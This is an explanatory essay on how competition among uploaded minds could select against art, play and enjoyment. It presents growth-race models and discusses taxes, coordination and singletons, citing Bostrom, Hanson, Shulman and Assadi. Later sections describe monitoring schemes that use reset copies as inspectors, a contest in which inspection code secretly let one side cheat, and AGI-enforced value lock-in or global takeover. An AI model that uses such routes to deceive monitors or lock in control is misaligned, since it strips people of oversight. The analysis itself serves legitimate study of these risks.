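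One participant in *Superintelligence 18* argued that uploads who cared about luxurious surroundings would lose out to rivals who were indifferent to them and concentrated entirely on the job. Another replied that surroundings can be luxurious without being very distracting. Both could be right, depending on the job. A virtual beach might not distract a contract lawyer, but an air traffic controller might do better in a plain room.

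### A race between lineages

Suppose two groups of lineages earn the same 10 per cent on their wealth in each period. The workers reinvest all of it. The rest spend a fifth of it on painting, friends and holidays, so their wealth grows by 8 per cent. If the workers start with 1 per cent of all wealth, their share after *n* periods is

share = 0.01 × 1.10<sup>*n*</sup> / (0.01 × 1.10<sup>*n*</sup> + 0.99 × 1.08<sup>*n*</sup>)

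The workers hold half when (1.10/1.08)<sup>*n*</sup> = 99, which gives

*n* = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.08) ≈ 250

If a period is a month, this takes about 21 years. For much of that time the workers would look unimportant, and after ten years they would still hold only about 8 per cent. If *s* is their present share, it rises in the next period by

*s*(1 − *s*) × 0.02 / average growth factor

This is a special case of the Price equation, the general formula for selection that Hendrycks cites. The workers' share of all wealth grows by about 0.02 percentage points a month when it is 1 per cent, and by nearly half a point a month when it is 50 per cent. Going from 50 to 99 per cent would take another 250 months.

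The next table keeps the workers at 10 per cent and varies how much the rest spend.

| Share of income the rest spend on enjoyment | Their growth per period | Periods until the workers hold half | Time if a period is a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 5,052 | 421 years |
| 5% | 9.5% | 1,009 | 84 years |
| 10% | 9% | 503 | 42 years |
| 20% | 8% | 250 | 21 years |
| 50% | 5% | 99 | 8 years |
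| 100% | 0% | 48 | 4 years |

Halving the gap roughly doubles the time. Starting with a smaller share of wealth makes less difference. If the workers began with a millionth of all wealth instead of a hundredth, they would need about 750 periods instead of 250. The rest are therefore little protected by the fact that few people care only about growth.

Unstable goals would protect them better. If more than about 1.8 per cent of the workers' wealth passed each period to members who had taken up hobbies, the workers' wealth would grow no faster than 8 per cent, and the workers would lose their advantage.

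The model assumes that both growth rates stay constant. Growth of 8 per cent multiplies wealth more than 200 million times in 250 periods, so these rates could last that long only if the supply of hardware kept up. But the formula for shares doesn't depend on the hardware supply keeping up. If both groups' growth slowed by the same factor, the workers would overtake the rest at the same point.

### All work and no fun

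In a scenario Bostrom calls All-Work-And-No-Fun, most of what makes life worth living disappears along with the people who are outcompeted. The winners may well be conscious, unlike the society left by his Mindless Outsourcers, but they no longer joke, dance, fall in love, play games or raise children for the sake of it. People do these things because the inclination to do them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and Bostrom sees no reason to be confident that it will keep helping. In future, non-stop repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal" of some measure of output might maximise fitness instead.

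He calls agents that keep consciousness and activities enjoyed for their own sake "eudaemonic". He does not predict that they will disappear, but uses the scenario to argue that we cannot rely on evolution to lead somewhere good just because it has produced intelligence and culture so far. Observers can exist only where evolution has produced them, so they would see a record of progress behind them even if life on nearly every other planet had died out early.

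Tomasik connects this scenario with bliss. He compares wireheading to films, video games, junk food and sex with contraception, which satisfy human wants without adding to human power or survival. Wanting such things would be a handicap against a competitor who didn't. By this standard, an upload who spends her evenings at the opera differs only in degree from one who holds her mood at its maximum, because both use hardware they could have used to acquire more. In the table of growth rates, the opera lover might be in the row for 5 per cent and the blissful upload in the row for 100.

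### Dying out and shrinking

Bostrom distinguishes two ways fitter rivals could outcompete eudaemonic agents. The rivals could gradually acquire the resources eudaemonic agents live on until none are left. Alternatively, the eudaemonic agents could survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and wealth kept falling.

What happens to the rest depends on the supply of hardware. If factories keep producing it fast enough, the rest grow richer in every period, though their share shrinks. If there is room for only 100,000 computers, and the two groups divide them in proportion to their wealth, the rest start with 99,000. They have about 50,000 after 250 periods and 1,000 after 500, and they lose the last one after about 880 periods, or 73 years.

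An upload in constant bliss who owned her hardware could live on her savings, though uploads like her would make up a shrinking share of the population. If she rented her hardware, a rent increase could kill her. An upload living in a simulated utopia would have better prospects if she knew it was a simulation, because she could go back to work. If she had forgotten, she would be as vulnerable as the blissful upload if her guardian failed.

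Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could stop much fitter competitors from seizing their property in the long run. Even if they survived as a shrinking share of the population, he would regard the outcome as a disaster, because the competitors would use up resources that could have supported more meaningful lives. But he also says that the aim should be to maximise the total resources eudaemonic agents possess, and that other agents could be beneficial if they enlarged that total. By that measure, it is hard to say whether the rest lose anything in the version of the race with unlimited hardware, because they end up vastly richer than they began but might otherwise have had the workers' half too. They clearly lose if the number of computers is fixed.

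### Art and play as signals

Poetry and parties might survive because they take a lot of time and effort. A peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because only a healthy bird can carry the burden. Wit and dancing may similarly show qualities that others cannot see directly, such as a quick mind or good allies. If uploads still needed to show such qualities, lineages that gave up art might lose customers and partners. Bostrom considers this reply and gives three reasons to doubt it.

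The weakest of the three is that many displays in nature exist to attract mates, while uploads reproduce by copying. People also show off to employers, rivals and friends, and an upload would still have to persuade somebody to pay for her copies.

He also expects cheaper ways to prove the same thing. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches, and an auditing firm might be able to inspect a mind directly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lawyer shows how clever she is by writing comic verse for ten hours a week. If her hardware costs $1.14 an hour, the verse costs about $590 a year, or $590,000 for a thousand copies of her. If an auditor charged $5,000 to test the snapshot they were all copied from, the copies would save almost all of that. The argument is strong for short-lived copies, because they hardly change after the test. It is weaker for an upload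 who has worked for decades since her last audit, or who won't let a stranger run a copy of her mind.

Bostrom's remaining reason is that a costly signal need not be valuable in itself. At potlatch ceremonies, rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth. A lineage could similarly run pointless calculations on expensive computers. Signalling would then continue without preserving anything that people now value in art.

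It is harder to argue that consciousness would survive as a signal than that poetry would. Nobody can observe another mind's experience directly, so consciousness could serve as a signal only through behaviour that an unconscious mind would find hard to imitate. Cheerfulness is easier to see, and in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom (2014) suggests that good moods may have evolved partly to show others that a person was healthy, well liked and confident about the future. If so, human brains are more cheerful than work alone requires, and an employer who could check an upload's health and record would have less reason to pay for the extra cheerfulness.

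### Whether enjoyment pays for itself

Another reply is that play is useful. Hanson points out in *Play Will Persist* that birds, turtles and fish all play, although nearly all animals live close to subsistence, as human foragers and farmers did. Young animals use an estimated 2 to 15 per cent of their daily calories on play, and it can be dangerous. One observer saw sea lions kill 26 seal pups, 22 of which had been playing just before the attack. Hanson infers that play must bring large benefits to be so widespread despite the energy it takes and the danger. He suggests that it helps animals and people to practise skills, discover new ways of doing things, build trust and settle rank, all of which uploads would still need to do.

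The seal figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they don't show how much of their time the surviving pups spent playing. The general inference is still reasonable for animals, but it is less secure for uploads, because a copy made from an expert at fifty has already practised. A tiger that has eaten may also gain little from another hour of hunting, so it gives up less by playing than it seems to, whereas an upload who can always sell another hour of work loses income whenever she plays. Hanson limits his own conclusion to the early upload era, when he expects uploads to play nearly as much as people have in the past. He says he can offer little assurance about the indefinite future.

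The race shows how useful enjoyment would have to be. The rest spend a fifth of their income on it and reinvest four-fifths. To keep up with the workers they need

0.8 × return on wealth = 10 per cent

so their painting and holidays would have to raise their return from 10 per cent to 12.5. If the return rose only to 11 per cent, they would grow by 8.8 per cent a period, and the workers would take about 35 years to reach half instead of 21. Selection would also still remove frills. If only the first hour of play each day paid for itself, a lineage that stopped after one hour would beat both the workers and the rest.

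Feeling good while working need not take time away from the job. Bostrom thinks the best mood for most work might be "joyful eagerness", in which case an economy of uploads could be close to paradise. The best mood might instead be a sullen or anxious concentration on avoiding mistakes. In surveys across the world, people rate their happiness at about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, which is some evidence that moderate happiness has been adaptive. But Bostrom says that a mood adaptive for hunters on the savannah may not be adaptive for edited minds working in virtual offices.

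HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism* argues nearly the opposite, that restless discontent served our ancestors better than contentment. Both accounts fit the fact that most people are fairly happy but seldom satisfied for long, though neither shows which mood would produce the best contracts for an employer.

### A result that nobody wanted

A world without art can arise without anyone choosing it. The workers reinvest while the others go on painting, so the workers multiply faster and become a larger share of the population. This would happen even if everyone, including the workers, preferred a mixed society.

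The rest might foresee this and still fail to act. Bostrom describes the survival of eudaemonic agents as a public good, meaning that everyone who values it benefits whether or not they paid. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a million uploads would each pay $1,000 to be sure that art survived, and that a fund could guarantee this if each gave $100. Each would gain $900. But if one upload's $100 raises the chance of success by one in a million, giving it is worth a tenth of a cent to her, so she keeps her money. The others do the same, and the fund stays empty. An upload who gave anyway would have $100 less to spend on copies, so this kind of generosity would become rarer.

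### Change before anyone has lost

Bostrom warns against inferring uploads' mood from their living conditions, because the digital equivalent of a drug or an operation could easily change it. In an unregulated economy, he expects the owners of capital to choose whichever mood brings the highest return. They could make that choice from a forecast before starting the first copy, whereas natural selection works only as the less fit fall behind.

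In the race, money invested with the workers for 60 months would grow about 305-fold, compared with 101-fold for money invested with the rest, so an investor who could work this out would have no reason to wait. If the holders of 40 per cent of all wealth invested it with the workers on the first day, the share of wealth growing at 10 per cent would jump from 1 to 41 per cent and reach half in about 20 months. An upload who wanted a loan might give up her evenings at the opera before any rival had undercut her, because she expected lenders to ask about them.

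When selection involves foresight, the outcome also depends on who is choosing. HedWeb describes a possible future in which societies plan each birth and select genes for the behaviour they are likely to produce. A gene for unselfishness would then spread because the planners wanted it, even if it had once been a handicap. Bostrom's investors would use the same kind of foresight, but they would select for profit, so they would prefer kind workers only if kindness was profitable.

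Investors could also be wrong about which uploads earn the most. Suppose they believed it was anxious ones, and put 99 per cent of all wealth into anxious lineages that grow by 9.9 per cent a period. If cheerful lineages could grow by 10 per cent, they would eventually hold most of the wealth, but on the figures in the table they would need 421 years to reach half. Until somebody noticed the mistake, most uploads would be needlessly anxious.

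## What could weaken or stop the selection

In the race between lineages, the rest spent a fifth of their income on enjoyment however rich they became. An upload whose living costs stay fixed would do much better. Suppose she has $1 million, earns 5 per cent a year on it, and pays $10,000 a year for her hardware and a modest life. In units of $10,000, she starts with 100 and spends 1 a year, so after *t* years she has

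wealth = 20 + 80 × 1.05<sup>*t*</sup>

A pure reinvestor who starts with the same sum and covers her rent by working would have 100 × 1.05<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. The saver spends all her time painting. Her first 20 units earn just enough to pay her costs for ever, and the other 80 grow as fast as the reinvestor's money. Her wealth therefore settles at 80 per cent of the reinvestor's, and after a century she has about $105 million.

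### When the saver loses anyway

This protection depends on how much she has at the start. With $200,000 her wealth would stay constant, and with $150,000 she would run out of rent money in the twenty-ninth year. It also protects only her wealth, because she is still one upload and her share of the population shrinks as others copy themselves. It assumes, too, that she invests as well as her rivals. If they earned 5.1 per cent, her wealth relative to theirs would halve about every 730 years.

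The result fails much faster under three other conditions. The table gives her wealth as a percentage of the pure reinvestor's.

| What happens to the saver | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 250 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her costs stay at $10,000 a year | 82% | 80% | 80% |
| She spends 1 per cent of her wealth each year | 62% | 38% | 9% |
| Her rent rises by 5 per cent a year | 50% | 0% | 0% |
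| Her costs stay fixed, but each year she has a 1 per cent chance of losing everything | 49% on average | 29% on average | 6% on average |

Spending 1 per cent of her wealth means spending a fifth of her income, so she is competing with the rest again. The danger of rising rent is easier to miss, because her wealth grows for about eighty years, to $9.9 million, and she is bankrupt twenty years later. Rents could rise like this if growing lineages were bidding for a limited number of computers. She could protect herself by owning her computer, or shares in the companies that rent computers out. In 1994 Hanson gave similar advice to people who expect uploads to drive down their wages. He told them to diversify into mutual funds and real estate, and perhaps to sell part of their future wages.

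Insecure property is harder to insure against. Bostrom imagines very productive agents robbing the others in a coup or a series of small attacks, or persuading governments to pass laws in their favour. The others could steal too, but he expects the more productive agents to gain on balance. A law that took 1 per cent of the saver's wealth each year would reduce it over time by about as much as if she spent an extra 1 per cent a year.

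### A race for things nobody owns

Even perfectly secure property protects only what somebody already owns. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who send "seeds", small self-reproducing ships, from one "oasis", such as a star, to the next. The first seed to arrive keeps the oasis, because property claims are hard to enforce against ships that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. The number of new colonies that each frontier colony can expect to found is

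*G* = *N*/*A*

where *N* is the number of seeds it launches and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. If *G* were above 1, some colonists could launch earlier or fly further, lose more seeds, and still not die out. They would take the lead, and others could overtake them in the same way. The frontier therefore speeds up until *G* is exactly 1. A colony that launches a million seeds then expects 999,999 of them to fail.

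Selection at such a frontier would work against any spending that doesn't help colonisation. A lineage that kept back a tenth of its resources for libraries and concerts would launch 900,000 seeds at the same speed. It would have a tenth fewer frontier colonies in each generation, and about half a per cent of the original number after fifty. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fell behind would not settle down to build lasting civilisations either, because they would keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry to catch up.

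Colonists who want to enjoy things such as concerts could still compete if they raced as hard as everyone else and postponed the enjoyment until nothing unclaimed remained within reach. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi credits Carl Shulman with an early version of this argument, from 2012. Carrying instructions for later would barely slow a seed. If they slowed it by one part in a billion, it would be one light-year behind after a billion light-years. Even that delay would eventually matter in an endless universe, but Assadi notes that the expansion of space in ours will cut groups of galaxies off from one another within tens of billions of years, after which no rival could arrive from outside.

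Selection also depends on the number of generations. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* assumes short hops, which give selection many generations to act. *Space races* points out that settlers who travel very long distances at once would go through few generations, and competition among them might lead to different strategies. Crossing a billion light-years takes 100 million generations in hops of ten light-years, but only ten generations in hops of 100 million light-years.

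Waiting works only if the colonists still want concerts when the race is over. Their lineage would have to preserve an unfulfilled wish, but Hanson assumes in his model that values vary or mutate enough for selection to act on them. Uploads have some advantage here, because a seed could carry a snapshot of someone who loves music and leave it switched off until the race ended. But whoever ran the ship in the meantime would have to follow the plan, and Assadi doubts that people would give up so much present enjoyment for such distant benefits. A great many people might also live unpleasant lives during the race.

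Both arguments assume that nobody regulates the race. Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

### What coordination would have to achieve

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is the historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

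Three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a defensive advantage so large that a group could safely ignore its competitors. The waiting colonists would rely on the last of these. Assadi assumes that without any of the three an evolutionary future is inevitable, which gives

chance of an evolutionary future ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage)

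where each probability takes the earlier failures as given. Someone who put them at 60, 70 and 80 per cent would have to accept a chance of at least 34 per cent. To dismiss the possibility, a person would have to be very confident of getting at least one of the three. The formula doesn't show that the result would be bad, since a future that nobody chose might still be a good one.

### Bans, taxes and subsidies

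Bostrom first considers preventing harmful variants from arising. Copying minds exactly would be relatively easy, and engineers could encrypt the plans of self-reproducing machines so that almost any random change would stop them working. But new kinds of mind could also come from shared modules, enhancements, new ideas or simply growing older. To prevent all of these, a government might have to forbid experiments and social change, and Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized" world would be undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, since some of the first uploads would already be willing to give up everything for growth, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them. He would reserve prevention for clear cases, such as laws against building powerful artificial intelligences with goals hostile to human values.

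A government could tax the hiring of mental modules instead of banning it, since a ban would lose all the work that modules do best. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds of the kind he calls eudaemonic. Suppose that an upload saves $3,000 a year by hiring a module for arithmetic, $600 by hiring one for language, and $400 by letting an executive module run her life. With an annual tax of $1,000 on each module, she would hire only the arithmetic module. Under a ban she could not hire that one either, and would lose the $3,000 saving.

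A tax could also keep each group's share of wealth constant. Suppose the workers and the rest each own half of all wealth and earn 10 per cent on it each period. The workers reinvest everything, and the rest spend a fifth of whatever they receive. If the government takes 11 per cent of the workers' income and gives it to the rest, both groups' wealth grows by 8.9 per cent a period. If the rest spent half of what they received, the tax would have to be 33 per cent. The right rate therefore depends on how much of its income the protected group spends.

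The tax needs to fall only on minds that would reduce the resources available to eudaemonic agents. Bostrom expects many other minds to be harmless or useful, much as other species are to people now.

### Why one country could not do it alone

Suppose a country with this 11 per cent tax has a neighbour of equal wealth that contains only workers and taxes nobody. The taxed country's wealth grows by 8.9 per cent a period and its neighbour's by 10 per cent. If a period is a month, the taxed country has a third of their combined wealth after less than six years and a tenth after eighteen. The tax has stopped selection among lineages inside the country, but selection among countries has replaced it. Bostrom concludes that a local power would eventually become marginal, die out or repeal its policy. It might repeal the policy early if it foresaw this.

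Shulman thinks the process could be very fast, because an economy of uploads might double within weeks. If two countries started with equal economies, and one doubled every three weeks and the other every four, the faster one would be about twenty times as large after a year. It might then be able to disarm the other. Governments that wanted to protect their uploads would have a strong reason to deregulate before that happened.

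Countries could agree to tax together. Assadi gives the example of fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who in the 1970s divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They watched one another, so they needed no outside authority. Uploads who can hide extra copies in a locked building would be harder to watch than fishing boats. States also have no court that can force them to keep a treaty. Assadi discusses two possible remedies. The parties could deposit money that they would lose if they cheated, or they could jointly build machines that enforce the agreement.

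### Alliances that nobody can leave

Efficient minds might not exterminate the others in a conflict. When two species compete for the same resources, the less efficient one usually dies out, but Bostrom points out that plants and animals can't negotiate. Uploads in a war over resources would probably form mixed and shifting alliances. Mind-scanning and control over motivation might also let them prove that they had permanently committed to one side, much as Nora could have accepted an edit that made her keep her promise to art.

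Suppose two coalitions are short of members and a group of painters belongs to neither. One coalition offers them protection and a tenth of its hardware for ever in return for their help. If it wins, its members can't rob the painters, because they made a commitment they are unable to break. The painters are then safe even though they are less productive than their allies.

Painters who joined the losing side would have no such protection, and every side would have spent resources on weapons and guards and suffered casualties. Bostrom also has to assume that nobody uses a weapon that kills all the participants. He calls this route a detour because the winning alliance would in effect be a singleton (a single world power), and he would rather create one without the war.

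### How a singleton might work

A singleton has no outside competitors, so no neighbour free of its taxes can overtake it. Bostrom says it could take many forms, including a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, an overwhelmingly powerful machine, or a moral code that provides for its own enforcement. It could leave people alone most of the time and permit experiments, as long as it could still step in if one went badly. It would also have to prevent its own members from becoming strong enough to overthrow it.

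Distance would make a singleton's laws hard to enforce, since a government on Earth couldn't send police to another galaxy in time. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a basic desire to obey those laws. One law would require colonists to check that their descendants had the same desire. The singleton could postpone settling space until it knew how to do this reliably. That would also prevent the race for unowned oases.

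He argues that human societies have tended to cooperate on larger and larger scales, and that this trend leads to a singleton. Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that a world state that lasted a million years would still cover only a tiny part of the time Earth can support life. Rapid growth could make conquest easier. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 per cent to about 15, and a similar acceleration might take some country from 15 per cent to 95. Whoever created a singleton that way would not have needed to consult anyone else about its laws.

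### Copies as police and inspectors

Rulers often cannot trust the people who enforce their laws. Shulman argues that a government could solve this problem with a superorganism. It would fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal upload and regularly replace them with fresh copies from the same saved state. There could be a police officer for every resident. At $10,000 a year each, the officers would use as much hardware as the residents they watched, so a government would probably reserve such close surveillance for people who could do serious damage.

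The same method might let rival powers trust a treaty. Shulman supposes that two governments, each staffed by a different superorganism, want to restrict a dangerous technology. They form inspection teams with copies from both sides and run them inside a program whose code both sides can read. Everyone can check what the inspectors see and hear. Each inspector has her own way to raise the alarm, and her messages are public and too short to hide a code. The governments also regularly return the inspectors to their saved states, so an inspector who has toured a rival's weapons laboratory forgets what she saw, and her own side can't use it to plan an attack. The governments could turn this arrangement into a singleton by adding more members.

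The scheme depends heavily on the shared program. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote nuclear disarmament inspection code that looked innocent but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program altered how many bytes of data it analysed, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A government could then get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Inspectors who all start from a few saved states are also vulnerable, because a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. Since they forget each visit, somebody else has to keep the records that would reveal a slow change.

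Shulman also worries that competition might produce uploads with inhuman values before anyone establishes a singleton, and that these uploads would then staff it. He suggests carefully choosing, testing and educating the earliest uploads so that the superorganisms descended from them would be kinder.

### A government that never changes its mind

The police who could enforce a limit on copying could also enforce a tyranny. Shulman says that incorruptible copies could defend a liberal democratic constitution or maintain a permanent totalitarian state, and nothing in the method makes the first outcome more likely. Dictatorships today depend on soldiers who may refuse to fire and officials who may defect. A dictator who found one obedient soldier could make a million copies of her and reset them every evening to keep them obedient.

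Dictators also die, and their successors often want something else. Assadi draws on a 2022 study of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden and colleagues to explain how a civilisation run by artificial general intelligence could preserve one set of values almost indefinitely. Machines could store detailed values with error correction and protect the computers that held them. They would not age, and if their goals began to drift, somebody could restore an earlier version. Much of this would apply to uploads. An uploaded ruler could keep a snapshot of herself for comparison and return to it whenever experience softened her. Uploads would preserve values less reliably in one respect, because nobody could write those values down exactly and check them.

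Bostrom concedes that a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime, and he leaves open whether anyone should work towards a singleton now. Assadi warns that attempts to stop competition from eroding values may fail or create serious new risks. Error correction and resets would preserve a bad law just as reliably as a good one. A singleton could reduce this danger by locking in only a few rules, such as a limit on copying and a secure way to replace the government, and leaving the rest open to revision. But somebody would still have to control the enforcers, and whoever did could break the other rules.

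### Hanson's advice to let uploads in

In 1994 Hanson recommended allowing uploads to live and work among ordinary people. He thought a ban would only delay uploads until another country, or somebody working in secret, made them. Hardware would get cheaper in the meantime, so when uploads arrived, their numbers would rise more suddenly and the first few would have a larger lead. The delay could therefore make the result more unequal and more dangerous.

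Hanson also argued that uploads could make almost everyone richer, because total wealth would rise even as wages fell. Suppose a human lawyer earns $50,000 from work and $50,000 from investments. If uploads cut her wage by 80 per cent and triple her investment income, she has $160,000. A colleague who had earned all $100,000 from work would have $20,000. If voters demanded action, Hanson would tax uploads and copies and compensate people like the colleague. He warned that politicians often fail to find such deals, and that some people who could have diversified would not, and would later ask the government to rescue them.

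Hanson argued for integrating uploads into human society to keep the peace. Short people could band together and kill all the tall ones, but they don't, partly because they have close friends who are tall and partly because another group, such as blond people, might be targeted next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations or slaves and their owners. Hanson therefore advised against banishing uploads to space or the seas, owning them as property, or taxing them especially heavily.

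This advice would help the saver, since she needs neighbours who respect her property. It would do little for the painters as a group, because a well-integrated worker who reinvests everything still outgrows a well-integrated painter. A tax to compensate humans for lost wages wouldn't change that unless it fell more heavily on the workers than on other uploads. Bostrom's tax does fall more heavily on them, but it singles out one kind of mind, and Hanson thinks such divisions lead to revolt. This conflict grows with the tax rate needed, from mild at 11 per cent to severe at 33.

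Hanson has the stronger case at first. Lending and trade on equal terms need no world government, and they leave room to change course. The slower races would also give people decades to measure how far the workers were pulling ahead before they had to consider anything permanent. Bostrom's case becomes stronger if the gap is large, if rents rise with wealth, or if somebody is about to launch the first seeds. A tax introduced on Earth after the launch could not recover the stars the seeds reached.
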